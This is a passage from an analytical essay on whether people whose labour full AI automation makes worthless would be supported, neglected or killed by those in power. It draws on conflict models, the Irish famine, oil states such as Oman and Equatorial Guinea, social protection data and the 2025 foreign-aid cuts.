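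Stalin's Soviet Union and the Khmer Rouge's Cambodia also fit the model poorly. Both governments killed huge numbers of people whose work they depended on, without facing an armed rival of comparable strength. The model works best for a struggle between two organised groups over public money. Fear or ideology can lead to mass killing where the model predicts none.

### If human labour were worth nothing

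Esteban and colleagues built their model to explain recent civil wars, so applying it to full automation is an extrapolation, but a fairly natural one. They intend E to cover every source of public revenue that needs little labour, which would include taxes on robots as well as oil.

Suppose all 1,000 units of revenue come from machines and the losers' work is worth nothing. Each loser then costs the winners some revenue and contributes none, so if f is above zero, killing any number of losers increases the winners' revenue. With f at 0.8, killing all 40 losers would raise it from 680 to 1,000.

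However, the most the winners can gain by killing the losers is what they would otherwise have to share with them. As calculated earlier, giving everyone $3 a day would cost about 0.5% of output after a tenfold rise. If the losers were entitled to only that much, and output equalled the 1,000 units of revenue, supporting 40 people would cost 2 units. Killing them would raise the winners' revenue by 0.2%, from 998 to 1,000. Esteban and colleagues leave out any cost of killing other than lost production, because including one would not change their general results. With a gain this small, though, even a slight risk of resistance or foreign sanctions would outweigh it.

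A right to a fixed share of machine income would create a stronger motive to kill or expropriate its holders than a right to subsistence would, because its cost would rise with output. This is an objection to the universal basic capital discussed earlier, but not a decisive one, since people with a large income could also use it to hire lawyers, gain allies or leave the country. Still, a right could endanger people who have no way to defend it.

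If f is zero, the winners keep all the revenue and have no financial reason to kill anyone. The losers receive nothing, and they starve because their labour is worthless and the model gives them no savings or land. Mass killing and death from exclusion are therefore alternatives in this extension of the model. Rulers might kill people who can enforce a claim on them and neglect the rest. The value of f depends partly on whether the losers could revolt, so if automated police made revolt hopeless, the main danger could shift from massacre to neglect.

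Mass killing would also require a clear division between groups. The model by Esteban and colleagues assumes two identifiable groups whose members act together. These groups could be classes, but most of their evidence concerns ethnic groups. A collapse in wages would hurt people of every ethnicity and religion, including relatives and supporters of those in power. That would make it hard to single out people whose work was no longer needed as an enemy, though a government could still use the crisis to turn on a minority it already disliked.

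In the model, a government has no reason to kill foreigners for their share of its revenue, because they don't receive any. People who lost their livelihoods in a poor country would therefore be in little danger of attack from a rich automated one, unless it wanted their land or minerals. For the same reason, the rich country would have no duty to feed them.

### Ireland in the 1840s

The argument over the Irish famine involves all three harms. A plant disease destroyed much of the potato crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846. Out of roughly 8.5 million people, about a million died over the following years and at least another million emigrated. Many of the poorest families had lived almost entirely on potatoes from small plots, which they often got in exchange for their labour. When the crop failed, these families lost their food, and few could earn enough to buy any other. Sen would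 call this a loss of entitlement.

Irish farmers and merchants kept exporting grain and livestock throughout the famine because people elsewhere could pay for them. In 1847 Ireland imported several times as much grain as it exported, so the exports alone do not show that it had plenty of food. The historian James Donnelly has argued that a ban on grain exports in the winter of 1846–47 would have helped people survive until the large imports arrived. Even with a ban, somebody would have had to buy the grain for families who had no money.

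The British government did that for a while. It first sold imported maize cheaply and then relied on public works, which employed more than 700,000 people at their peak in March 1847 but often paid too little to feed a family. That summer its soup kitchens fed about three million people a day. It closed them in the autumn and left Irish property owners to pay for most further relief through a local tax. Over the famine the Treasury spent around £8 million, partly as loans, compared with the £20 million the government had paid in the 1830s to compensate slave owners for abolition.

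Few historians think the government wanted to exterminate the Irish. Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official in charge of relief, saw the famine as an opportunity to reform Irish society, and he and his colleagues feared that generous relief would make people dependent. That is different from killing people on purpose. *Famine Clearances*, an encyclopedia article, reports that the evictions, more than anything else in the famine, fed the nationalist belief that British policy was genocidal. Whether the policy was legally genocide depends on a definition written a century later.

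Parliament made the evictions worse in 1847 with the Gregory clause, which denied public relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre. Its supporters complained that the poor rate already exceeded the yearly rent of the land in many places, according to Ask About Ireland's *Gregory Clause*. Of the 125 members present, many of them Irish, only nine voted against it. A hungry family with two acres now had to give up its land to get relief, which left it nowhere to plant next year's crop.

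Landlords also had to pay the poor rate on every holding valued at £4 or less. The Irish Times' *Tenants evicted to avoid poor rates* describes this as their main incentive for clearing their estates. At a rate of 10 shillings in the pound, or half a holding's official value, a landlord with 100 tenants on £4 holdings would owe £200 a year, whether or not they paid rent. By evicting them and letting the land as a few large farms, he could pass about half that bill to the new tenants and collect rent again.

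Esteban and colleagues describe how a duty to support people makes it profitable to get rid of them, and the Irish poor rate had this effect. Landlords gained by removing their tenants, not by killing them, and some paid for tenants' passage to North America because it cost less than supporting them at home. But removal was often fatal. Evicted families built shelters of branches and turf on waste ground, where, according to *Famine Clearances*, enormous numbers died of disease, cold or hunger. Many went to a workhouse only when close to death.

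Landlords could lose their property too, but Tipperary Studies' *The Famine in South Tipperary Part Four* (2021) points out that a threat to a landlord's property was not the same as a threat to his life. It reports that many landlords were deep in debt before the famine and could not cope with unpaid rents and rising poor rates. In 1849 Parliament created a court to sell indebted estates. This led to another wave of evictions, because land without poor tenants was more attractive to buyers. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ gives the example of Lord Gort's estate in County Galway, from which 440 people were evicted.

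Whether the evictions were expropriation depends on how far back one looks. The landlords legally owned the land, so they were mostly enforcing property rights, although tenants in much of Ireland got nothing for cabins they had built themselves. But many of those rights went back to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when English governments confiscated most of the land that Irish Catholics owned. Two centuries later, descendants of those Catholics died because they owned no land, without any new confiscation being needed.

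Landlords had an incentive to evict because each had to pay for the poor on his own estate. From 1849 Parliament spread a little of the cost across Ireland, but it refused to make Britain share it. If taxpayers throughout the United Kingdom had paid for relief, evicting a starving family would not have noticeably lowered its landlord's tax bill.

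## Would those in power support people whose labour they do not need?

Governments would probably go on supporting people whose labour they no longer needed where those people could still vote and their votes still counted. Elsewhere, this is much less certain. Rulers have long had selfish reasons to keep their people alive, because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers and feared revolt. AI could weaken all these reasons at once. States funded by oil already depend less on their people, and how well they look after them varies enormously. In Oman, the child death rate fell by 94% between 1971 and 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which earned about as much per person from natural resources, more than one child in ten was still dying in 2010.

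### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and political power, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling, rather than out of kindness. A state that taxes wages earns more if its people are healthy and well educated, so its spending on schools and clinics brings in more tax later. Suppose that educating a child costs $100,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by $500,000 (both figures are invented). At a tax rate of 30%, the state would get back $150,000, but it would get back nothing if machines did all the work.

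The theory's name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies brought in 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If a government came to depend on AI companies to that extent, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

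States have also needed healthy soldiers. Britain began to fund school meals for poor children in 1906 partly because so many volunteers for the Boer War had been unfit to serve. In a much older example from Drago and Laine, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth then became less concentrated. Armies of machines could concentrate power again if only a few people controlled them.

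Kulveit and colleagues add that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that a government that harms their families too badly risks being overthrown. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize control of the Soviet Union, a KGB special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. Automated forces would have no families to protect, though their developers could train them to refuse unlawful orders. AI can also help governments stop protests early. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research showing that local governments in China buy facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the technology reduces further unrest.

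Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes how the rich could stop needing other people. A family that owns a car factory now sells cars, employs cooks and gardeners, and pays tax at every step. It could instead use the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house. No money would change hands, so income and sales taxes would collect nothing. Unlike feudal lords, who needed peasants to feed them, these families would need nobody. Carvalho imagines them dismantling public health care and pensions until the rest of the population is "left for dead, or worse". He calls this a tail risk, an extreme outcome that he considers possible but unlikely.

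Peter Frase describes a darker scenario in *Four Futures* (Jacobin, 2011), which asks what might follow capitalism if machines did all the work. His answer depends on whether resources are abundant or scarce, and whether society is equal or hierarchical. If resources are scarce and society is hierarchical, the rich no longer need the poor but still fear them. They could buy the poor off, hide from them in guarded enclaves or kill them, which Frase calls "exterminism". He thinks the first two options would be unstable, because concessions encourage further demands and the people outside the walls might one day break in. Frase describes the poor in such a world as "merely a danger and an inconvenience", as Szetela notes in a review of Frase's later book on the subject.

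Frase presents his futures as simplified types, not forecasts, and this one depends on resources being too scarce to share. Drago and Laine acknowledge that self-interest is only one reason states came to treat people better. Moral ideas also changed, and countries became rich enough to help the poor without bankrupting themselves. AI might leave those moral ideas intact, and it would make helping the poor much more affordable.

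A state can stop needing its citizens as conscripts and still support them. The United States ended the military draft in 1973, yet its public social spending rose from about 13% of output in 1980 to around 20% in recent years. But the country still needed Americans as workers and taxpayers, and they could still vote.

### Sharing out of fear

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites let poorer people vote because they feared revolution, even though they knew these voters would raise taxes on the rich. A promise to hand out money instead would have been hard to believe. People can usually threaten revolt only for a while, such as during a slump or after a lost war, and the poor knew that the elite could stop paying once the danger passed. The vote made the promise believable because poorer people could then set future taxes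 themselves. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining why Acemoglu and Robinson shared that year's economics prize with Simon Johnson, calls this kind of difficulty in making believable promises a commitment problem.

A simplified version shows how the frequency of the threat matters. Suppose that a poor person has 20 units of income a year and would have 50 after a revolution. The elite pay T units in any year when people could revolt, and nothing in other years. If people could revolt this year, and the chance that they could do so in any later year is q, the payments are worth as much to them as a steady yearly income of

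T × (1 − β(1 − q))

where β is how much they value income next year compared with income this year. They will revolt unless this is at least 30. The table assumes that β is 0.9 and that the elite can pay at most 60.

| Chance of a threat in later years (q) | Value of receiving 60 whenever people could revolt | What the elite must do |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | Pay |
| 50% | 33 | Pay |
| 10% | 11.4 | Extend the vote |

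A government that constantly faces a threat of revolution can placate people with payments, but if the threat is rare, it gives them the vote, because they wouldn't trust it to keep paying once the threat had passed. Acemoglu and Robinson give this as one reason for Germany's early welfare state. Germany's socialist movement was strong enough to be a lasting threat, so the government could make credible concessions without giving up power.

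If people could never revolt, the elite in this model would neither pay them nor give them the vote. People who already had the vote would be safer, since the elite would have to take it away first. *A Theory of Political Transitions*, also by Acemoglu and Robinson, points out that higher taxes give the rich a reason to oppose democracy. In their later work, the rich overthrow it when a coup would cost them less than the taxes they would save. An automated army might make a coup much cheaper. As with mass killing, the rich would have a much stronger motive for a coup if they had to share a large part of their income than if they only had to pay for bare subsistence.

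European history gives the theory some support. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. The Dutch king reportedly said he had turned from a conservative into a liberal overnight. But fear of revolution cannot explain every extension of the vote. New Zealand's parliament gave women the vote in 1893 without any danger of an armed uprising by women. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that many members of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because it would make politicians spend money on things like sanitation instead of favours for their supporters.

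### What oil states do with their money

A government funded by oil needs less from its people than one funded by taxes, so oil states are the closest thing to a test of the pessimistic argument. The table compares three of them. The mortality figures for Oman and Equatorial Guinea come from *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023). Norway's mortality figures and all the output figures are approximate, and the output figures are adjusted for differences in prices.

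| | Norway | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person, early 2020s | $100,000 | $40,000 | $18,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 15 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 3 | 9 | 109 |
| Income without work | Pensions and disability benefits for residents | Since 2024, a pension for citizens from age 60 and an allowance for every child | Little beyond a scheme for formal employees |

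Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor around 1970. Each then had a single autocrat for decades, and between 1995 and 2014 each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the money. If children there had been as likely to survive in 2010 as children in Oman, about 4,000 fewer would have died each year.

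Oman's rulers were not always generous. Sultan Said, who ruled when oil production began in the 1960s, spent 75% of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". A Marxist rebellion was growing in the south, and by 1970 another group was organising attacks elsewhere. That July the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. He and the British believed that only development could prevent a revolution. The number of children in school rose from 750 to 10,000 within months, and the number of schools from 3 to 68 by 1973.

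Eibl and Hertog tested whether the same thing happened elsewhere. They compared each oil-rich country where an organised movement was trying to take over the central government with a weighted mix of countries that had no such movement. Over the next 15 years, the threatened oil states enrolled about 15 percentage points more of their young people in secondary school than the comparison groups did. Separatist rebellions had no consistent effect, and neither did threats to governments without oil, which had less money to spend. The enrolment result rests on only nine threatened oil states, and the pattern appeared only where the movement was left-wing. Still, it suggests that rulers spend oil money on welfare mainly when they fear losing power.

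This finding only partly supports the pessimists. Qaboos had defeated the rebels by 1976, but Oman kept improving its health care for decades afterwards. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last because withdrawing them gives people a reason to unite against the government. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler could still return to repression, and that AI would make this easier by detecting threats early and supplying armed drones. We don't yet know what Gulf rulers would do without fear of unrest, because they have not ruled without it. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, for example, the king of Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion in new spending.

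Norway shared its oil wealth without a rebellion. Drago and Laine put its national fund at more than $300,000 per citizen. The country's budget guideline is to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or around $9,000 per citizen, just under the $10,000 a year assumed earlier as the cost of staying alive in a rich country. The money goes into the state budget, not to individuals. Norway was already a stable democracy with capable officials and little corruption when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

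Researchers no longer agree that resources are generally a curse. Most of the studies that Eibl and Hertog review found worse health or education in countries with more resource income. But many of them compared oil states with equally rich countries that had no oil. Oil states would have been much poorer without oil, so this comparison makes oil's effect look worse than it is. A few studies that avoided this mistake found that resources improved people's lives. The political evidence is also mixed. A 2015 review by Michael Ross concluded that oil tends to keep autocrats in power, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship.

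None of these countries has run without human labour. Norway still raises most of its revenue from other sources, and even neglected Equatorial Guineans can farm or find some paid work. Under full automation, the same degree of neglect could do far more harm, unless people had land they could live off.

### What support would cost a selfish ruler

The pessimistic argument is weaker when support is cheap. As calculated earlier, $3 a day for everyone would cost about 0.5% of world output if output rose tenfold. A ruler who cares only about his own income and expects to stay in power for 20 years would lose up to 20 years of income if he were overthrown. Spending 0.5% of his income each year on his people would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly risk of his overthrow by one in 4,000. So neglect would be the better choice for him only if AI made revolt almost impossible.

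This calculation could fail if surveillance reduced the risk just as much for less money, or if the payments were too small to buy peace. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while giving away a small share can trigger it. They also find that paying people directly prevents conflict better than giving the money to local governments. Within months of Qaboos's coup in Oman, British diplomats reported that the new government was winning back people in the rebel region, which is more encouraging than Frase's warning that concessions only create new demands.

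Drago and Laine add that governments compete with each other, so a country that taxed its AI companies to support its people might fall behind one that let them reinvest everything. How far behind depends on whether the cost grows with the economy. Suppose two countries' economies would otherwise each grow by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation, and each unit of capital produces one unit of output a year. If one country spends a fixed amount on keeping its people alive, equal to 0.5% of output in the first year, its economy will never be more than about 3% smaller than its rival's, because the payment soon becomes a trivial share of output. If it instead gave its people 5% of output every year, its economy would be about 63% smaller after 20 years. Competition is therefore a serious obstacle to sharing the wealth widely, but it gives governments little reason to let people starve.

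The blogger Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, thinks it fairly likely that democracies would tax the fortunes made from AI. He argues that if several AI companies kept each other in check, nobody could assemble a coalition strong enough to overthrow the government, just as nobody can today. Voters who oppose wealth taxes now might also change their minds when faced with "immortal unemployed plutocrats". He was replying to an essay by Laine that later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*.

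In a very rich economy, supporting people whose labour is not needed would take little altruism, as the earlier figures on charity show. A 2011 review by Christoph Engel found that when people in experiments can share money with a stranger who has no power over them, they give away about 28% on average, and more than a third give nothing. The sums are small and the participants know that researchers are watching, so these results are weak evidence of how the owners of robots would treat millions of strangers. Carvalho fears that rich families who relied on robots would seldom meet other people and would stop feeling part of the same society as them.

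### People who already live without working

Rich countries spend about 8% of their output on public pensions, which shows that a society can support many people who don't work. Pensioners are in an unusually strong position, though, because they vote in large numbers, most of them paid taxes for decades, and younger voters hope to draw pensions themselves one day.

Disabled people who have never worked are a harder test than retired workers, and they get less. In the United States, the average retired worker receives about $2,070 a month from Social Security in 2026. Supplemental Security Income, a federal programme for poor people who are old or disabled, requires no record of past work and pays a single person at most $994 a month. In this case, past contributions roughly double what a person receives, but someone without them can still get about $11,900 a year, slightly more than the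 assumed cost of staying alive.

Governments support some people who neither vote nor contribute economically. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2010 that human dignity entitles everyone to a minimum standard of living. In 2012 it applied this to asylum seekers and ordered the government to raise their benefits, which had not gone up since 1993. American states feed their prisoners, although keeping a person in prison costs tens of thousands of dollars a year and nearly all states bar prisoners from voting. These governments obey courts, and both groups live inside their borders, where neglect would be easy to see.

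Such protection can disappear quickly, as it did in Nazi Germany. In 1940 and 1941, doctors and officials gassed about 70,000 disabled people, many of whom they judged incapable of useful work. Propaganda had presented disabled people as a burden on the healthy. After public protests, including sermons by the bishop of Münster, Hitler stopped the gassing programme, but staff in many institutions kept killing patients with drugs and starvation. Public opinion had some influence even in a dictatorship, but not enough to save most of the patients.

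Full automation would make people without jobs the majority, so they could easily outvote the owners of machines if elections still decided policy. But claims to support based on past work would fade with each generation. The first redundant workers could point to decades of taxes. Their grandchildren would have no such record, so their support would have to rest on citizenship, on ownership or on the idea that everyone deserves to live.

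### Which promises would be hardest to break?

Ordinary benefits are among the easiest forms of support to withdraw. Ephram Nestor had paid into American Social Security for 19 years when the government deported him in 1956 for having once been a Communist. It then stopped his pension, and in 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that his contributions had given him no contractual right to it. If a benefit is fixed in cash, inflation can reduce its value without the government passing any law. This could cause people with no other income to starve, even if nobody decided that they should.

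A constitutional right is stronger where the government obeys its judges. When Latvia cut pensions by 10% during a financial crisis in 2009, its constitutional court overturned the cut within months and ordered the state to repay the money. But AI could weaken this kind of protection. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, the legal system might become too complex for people to use without AI's help.

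A public fund can pay people without a new tax each year, but politicians may still control the payments. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a fund that pays every resident a yearly dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand. A fund can also lose its money without anyone deciding to cut payments. Nauru, a Pacific island that once depended on phosphate mining, had trust funds worth more than a billion Australian dollars around 1990, but bad investments and overspending had consumed most of that by the early 2000s.

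Shares that people own individually would probably be harder to take, especially if the companies were in several countries. A government would have to seize them openly, and rich shareholders might resist because their own property depends on the same laws. But in 2010 Hungary told about three million people with private pension accounts to hand their savings to the state or lose future state pension rights, and nearly all complied.

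Companies' voluntary promises have already proved unreliable. OpenAI used to limit its investors' returns, initially to 100 times their investment, and any further profit was to go to its non-profit parent. Alexander thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, since the parent might have used the money to fund a basic income. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the limit and instead gave the non-profit about 26% of its shares.

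All of these guarantees depend on who controls the machines that enforce the law. Alexander therefore suggests that governments check whether AI companies have told their models to obey the company or the government when the two conflict. That would protect people only if the government still answered to them. Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that people should demand lasting guarantees while those in power still need their work and fear their anger, because a later promise would depend entirely on goodwill.

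## Which populations would be most exposed?

The people most exposed to a collapse in wages would be landless workers in poor countries that own neither AI nor much mineral wealth. Most have few savings, their governments could not afford to replace their pay, and they have no vote in the countries where the profits from AI would go. Farmers with secure land would be safer. The foreign aid cuts of 2025 show how quickly rich countries can withdraw support from people abroad, although researchers disagree about how many deaths the cuts have caused.

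### Who has something besides a wage

People who lose their wages must live on property, transfers or home-grown food, and transfers are scarce in poor countries. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimates that 52% of the world's people had at least one social protection benefit in 2023. The farming figures in the table are approximate.

| Country group | People with at least one benefit | Spending on social protection, excluding health | Workers in farming |
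|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 86% | 16.2% of output | 3% |
| Upper-middle income | 71% | 8.5% | 20% |
| Lower-middle income | 32% | 4.2% | 40% |
| Low income | 10% | 0.8% | 60% |

Even these figures overstate how well people are protected, because the one benefit a person receives may be a small child allowance. Only about one in six unemployed people worldwide receives unemployment benefit.

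Savings would not last long either. The bank Credit Suisse estimated that the median adult in Africa had about $1,000 in wealth in 2020, including any house, land or animals.

Many poor families also depend partly on wages that relatives earn abroad. Migrants sent about $685 billion home to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, according to the World Bank, roughly four times what rich countries gave in aid in 2025. In Tajikistan, this money equals almost half of national output. If machines replaced Tajik builders in Russia, their families would lose that income even if no jobs in Tajikistan were automated.

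Low pay gives workers some protection at first, because a robot has to be much cheaper to replace a Malawian porter earning $3 a day than to replace an American warehouse worker. But a low-paid garment worker competes with machines anywhere in the world, because European shops can buy shirts from an automated factory instead.

Some people in rich countries would be exposed too. In the United States, most adults under 65 who have no disability and no child under 14 can get federal food benefits for only three months in three years unless they work, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month. States can request exemptions for areas with unemployment above 10%, which would help if employment collapsed across the economy. Roughly 14 million unauthorised immigrants don't qualify for these benefits.

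### Why a national basic income stops at the border

Most countries have little AI hardware to tax. Researchers working with Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they tracked, and China about 15%. A 2025 survey of cloud providers by Oxford researchers found AI chips for rent in only about 30 countries, hardly any of them in Africa.

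*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* includes foreign ownership in its model. The income from AI that reaches a country's own people, before tax, is

(1 − ζ) × p × AI

where ζ is the share of the AI that foreigners own, p is the price of AI services and AI is the amount used. If foreigners own all of it, ζ is 1 and nothing is left to share. Growiec and colleagues observe that for the people of that country, it makes no difference whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems keep the money.

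A basic income in the United States would not reach people in poor countries. Their governments could set up their own, but would have little money to fund them. Burundi produces less than $1,000 per person a year in international dollars, so paying everyone there three dollars a day ($1,095 a year) would cost more than the country's entire output, even before any job losses.

Poor countries could still tax what their people buy from foreign AI companies. If each person spent $50 a year on AI services and the government took 20%, the tax would raise $10 per person a year, or less than three cents a day, and revenue would fall as people lost their wages. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal to make companies contribute to a public fund in proportion to their sales in each country. Companies couldn't avoid this charge by moving their capital, but it would still raise very little where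 customers are poor.

Minerals offer a better tax base, since robots and computers need them and a mine can't move. But the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, exports only about 80 cents' worth of goods per person per day, and mining costs take up much of that. Prices would have to rise a lot before minerals could support the whole population. Countries without minerals would need money from abroad, which is why Growiec and colleagues say that full automation would require a globally administered basic income.

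Foreign-owned AI could still keep people alive through free medical advice or better seeds, even if their government received no money from it. These benefits would most help people who already have land or some income, because someone without land can't use advice on growing maize.

### Would farmers be safer?

A family that eats what it grows can survive without a wage. The world has more than 500 million farms smaller than two hectares, and they produce about a third of its food. By this reasoning, the people usually counted as the poorest might be among the least affected by a collapse in wages.

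Few small farmers are self-sufficient, though. Surveys in eastern and southern Africa commonly find that half or more of rural households buy more staple grain than they sell, often using wages from work on other people's farms. Growing enough food also takes fertiliser. At the pre-fertiliser yield of one tonne per hectare, a family of five needs about 1.25 hectares to feed itself, but the average farm in Malawi is well under one hectare. A Malawian family that could no longer afford fertiliser would probably run short of food in most years.

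These farmers also need to keep their land. In a 2024 survey of 108 countries by the research project Prindex, 23% of adults thought they might lose their home or land against their will within five years. About 90% of rural land in Africa has no formal record of ownership, according to a 2013 World Bank study, and families hold it by custom instead. Custom works well enough while nobody powerful wants the land. If demand from machine owners raised its value, a government could expropriate it by declaring it state property, then lease it out, leaving the family without land or a wage.

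### The Invisibility Hypothesis

Exclusion could also begin long before machines can do everyone's work. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, March 2026) argues that AI systems will increasingly decide who gets loans, contracts, insurance and public help, and will favour "machine-legible" people, whose identity, transactions and output the systems can check. A street trader without records is "economically invisible", however useful her work. If a bank's software refuses her a loan, she does less business and produces fewer records, so the next system is more likely to refuse her too.

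Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures for the Global South. In the best, AI gives people everywhere expert knowledge and services. In the worst, "From Exploitation to Irrelevance", a few regions or individuals control production and no longer need anyone else's labour or markets. Poor countries would still have land and minerals, but foreigners could extract these with little local help. Lechuga López and Lara consider a middle path most plausible, in which today's inequalities deepen and informal workers slowly lose access to credit, insurance and public services. They also expect elites in poor countries to stay connected, so exclusion would divide people within countries as well as between them.

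The paper offers little evidence for any of this. Its only figure consists of three world maps of output per person, corruption and population. They show that most people live in poorer countries with weaker institutions, but not that automated systems shut those people out. The paper otherwise relies on citations and the contrast with colonial rule, and it does not test its hypothesis.

Other research partly supports the idea. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a biometric identity check that the Indian state of Jharkhand began to require before people could collect subsidised grain. In a randomised trial covering some 15 million people, the check did not reduce corruption, but people who had not linked an identity number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits on average. In 2017 an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, Santoshi Kumari, died after her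 family lost its ration card. Her mother said she had starved, while officials blamed malaria.

Governments that want to help poor people can also use AI to find those whom officials would miss. In 2020 Togo used phone records and machine learning to choose poor people for emergency cash payments. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) found that this wrongly left out 4 to 21% fewer people than the geographic methods the government had considered. Using a full register of households would have left out fewer still, but Togo didn't have one. The phone-based method also missed people without phones.

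### People whose labour nobody wanted

Some rural people in Asia have lost their land without finding work to replace it. In *To Make Live or Let Die?*, the anthropologist Tania Li (2010) argued that nobody was likely to need their labor, so they were not a reserve of workers for factories to call on later. She asked who would keep them alive, and why.

Li's fieldwork in the highlands of Sulawesi, Indonesia, shows how people can lose land without anyone seizing it. In the 1990s, highlanders began to plant cacao on land they had previously shared, and whoever planted the trees came to own the plot. Some families then fell into debt and sold their land to neighbours. Earlier generations of landless people might have found work in a growing town. In *Surplus Populations*, Li criticises the World Bank for assuming that every country would eventually move its people from farms to factories. She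 points out that new factory jobs in China don't help a displaced Sulawesi highlander.

Li contrasted Indonesia with India, where activists had won some legal protection. In 2001 a civil liberties group petitioned the Supreme Court because people in Rajasthan were going hungry while the government held more than 50 million tonnes of grain. The court ordered states to carry out their existing food programmes and to give schoolchildren cooked lunches. Later laws entitled rural households to 100 days of paid work a year and up to two-thirds of the population to cheap grain. Today about 800 million Indians get free grain, usually five kilograms each a month. That supplies about a quarter of the calories a person needs, so by itself it would slow starvation but not prevent it.

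In Indonesia, the army and its allies killed at least half a million people in 1965 and 1966, including many members of peasant organisations. Li argued that the killings destroyed the movement that might have demanded similar protection, and left people who lost their land with nobody to defend them.

The contrast is less clear in the death rates. In 2010 about 58 of every 1,000 Indian children died before the age of five, compared with about 34 in Indonesia, which was roughly twice as rich. Indonesia has also introduced cash payments for poor families and public health insurance for most of its people. A legal right to food helps, but it doesn't make up for poverty or bad health care. Li did not measure mortality, so her work is better evidence that people can become unnecessary to an economy than that those people then die.

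### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Landless Indians could at least sue their own government, but people whose governments are too poor to support them would depend on foreign aid. The recent aid cuts are the best available test of how reliable that aid is.

On 20 January 2025, the Trump administration suspended most American foreign aid. In March it said it would cancel 83% of the programmes run by USAID, the government's main aid agency. Britain, Germany, France and others also made cuts. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, according to the OECD (2026). Their aid totalled $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their income, down from 0.34% the year before. IISD's *ODA in historic decline* reports that the United States cut its aid by 56.9% and accounted for three-quarters of the fall.

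The OECD projects that aid will fall a further 6.9% in 2026, and that aid to sub-Saharan Africa will fall 11.6%, according to RTP's *Ajuda ao Desenvolvimento deve cair este ano 6,9%* (2026). Several major donors have chosen to prioritize military spending over aid, as SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026) describes.

Spending on cancelled programmes did not always stop at once. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, compared USAID's spending in the year to September 2025 with the year before. It also tracked new commitments, which indicate what the agency will spend later.

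| Recipient | Fall in spending | Fall in new commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | 57% | 94% |
| Somalia | 49% | 62% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 42% | 68% |
| South Sudan | 41% | 64% |
| All countries | 23% | 43% |

Spending on humanitarian aid, which includes emergency food, fell by 27% that year, and new commitments fell by 62%. These figures understate the full effect of the cuts, which began more than three months into the year. American cuts to the World Food Programme ended food aid for 2.4 million people in Yemen alone.

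### How the Lancet study reached 14 million deaths

A study in the medical journal *The Lancet* projected in mid-2025 that the cuts could cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. The researchers first looked back at 133 low- and middle-income countries from 2001 to 2021. Their statistical model has roughly this form:

death rate = country's usual level × effect of USAID funding × effect of other conditions

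The other conditions include income, schooling, clean water, health spending and shocks such as the pandemic. After adjusting for these, countries that received at least $7.10 per person a year from USAID had 15% fewer deaths than those that received less than $1.97. Countries just above $1.97 had 6% fewer, and the next group had 9% fewer. As a check, the researchers looked at deaths from injuries, which most aid should not affect, and found no clear link to funding.

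Researchers set USAID funding to zero in a model and concluded that the agency had prevented about 92 million deaths over 21 years. For their forecast, they assumed that funding would fall by 83% in 2025 and end completely from 2026. The forecast ranges from 8.5 million to 19.7 million deaths.

Both assumptions now look too pessimistic. Actual spending fell much less in the first year, and Congress kept most of the health budget. The model also has countries lose the benefit of aid as soon as they lose the funding, but clinics and trained nurses do not disappear the day the money stops, and a country's own government may pay for some of them.

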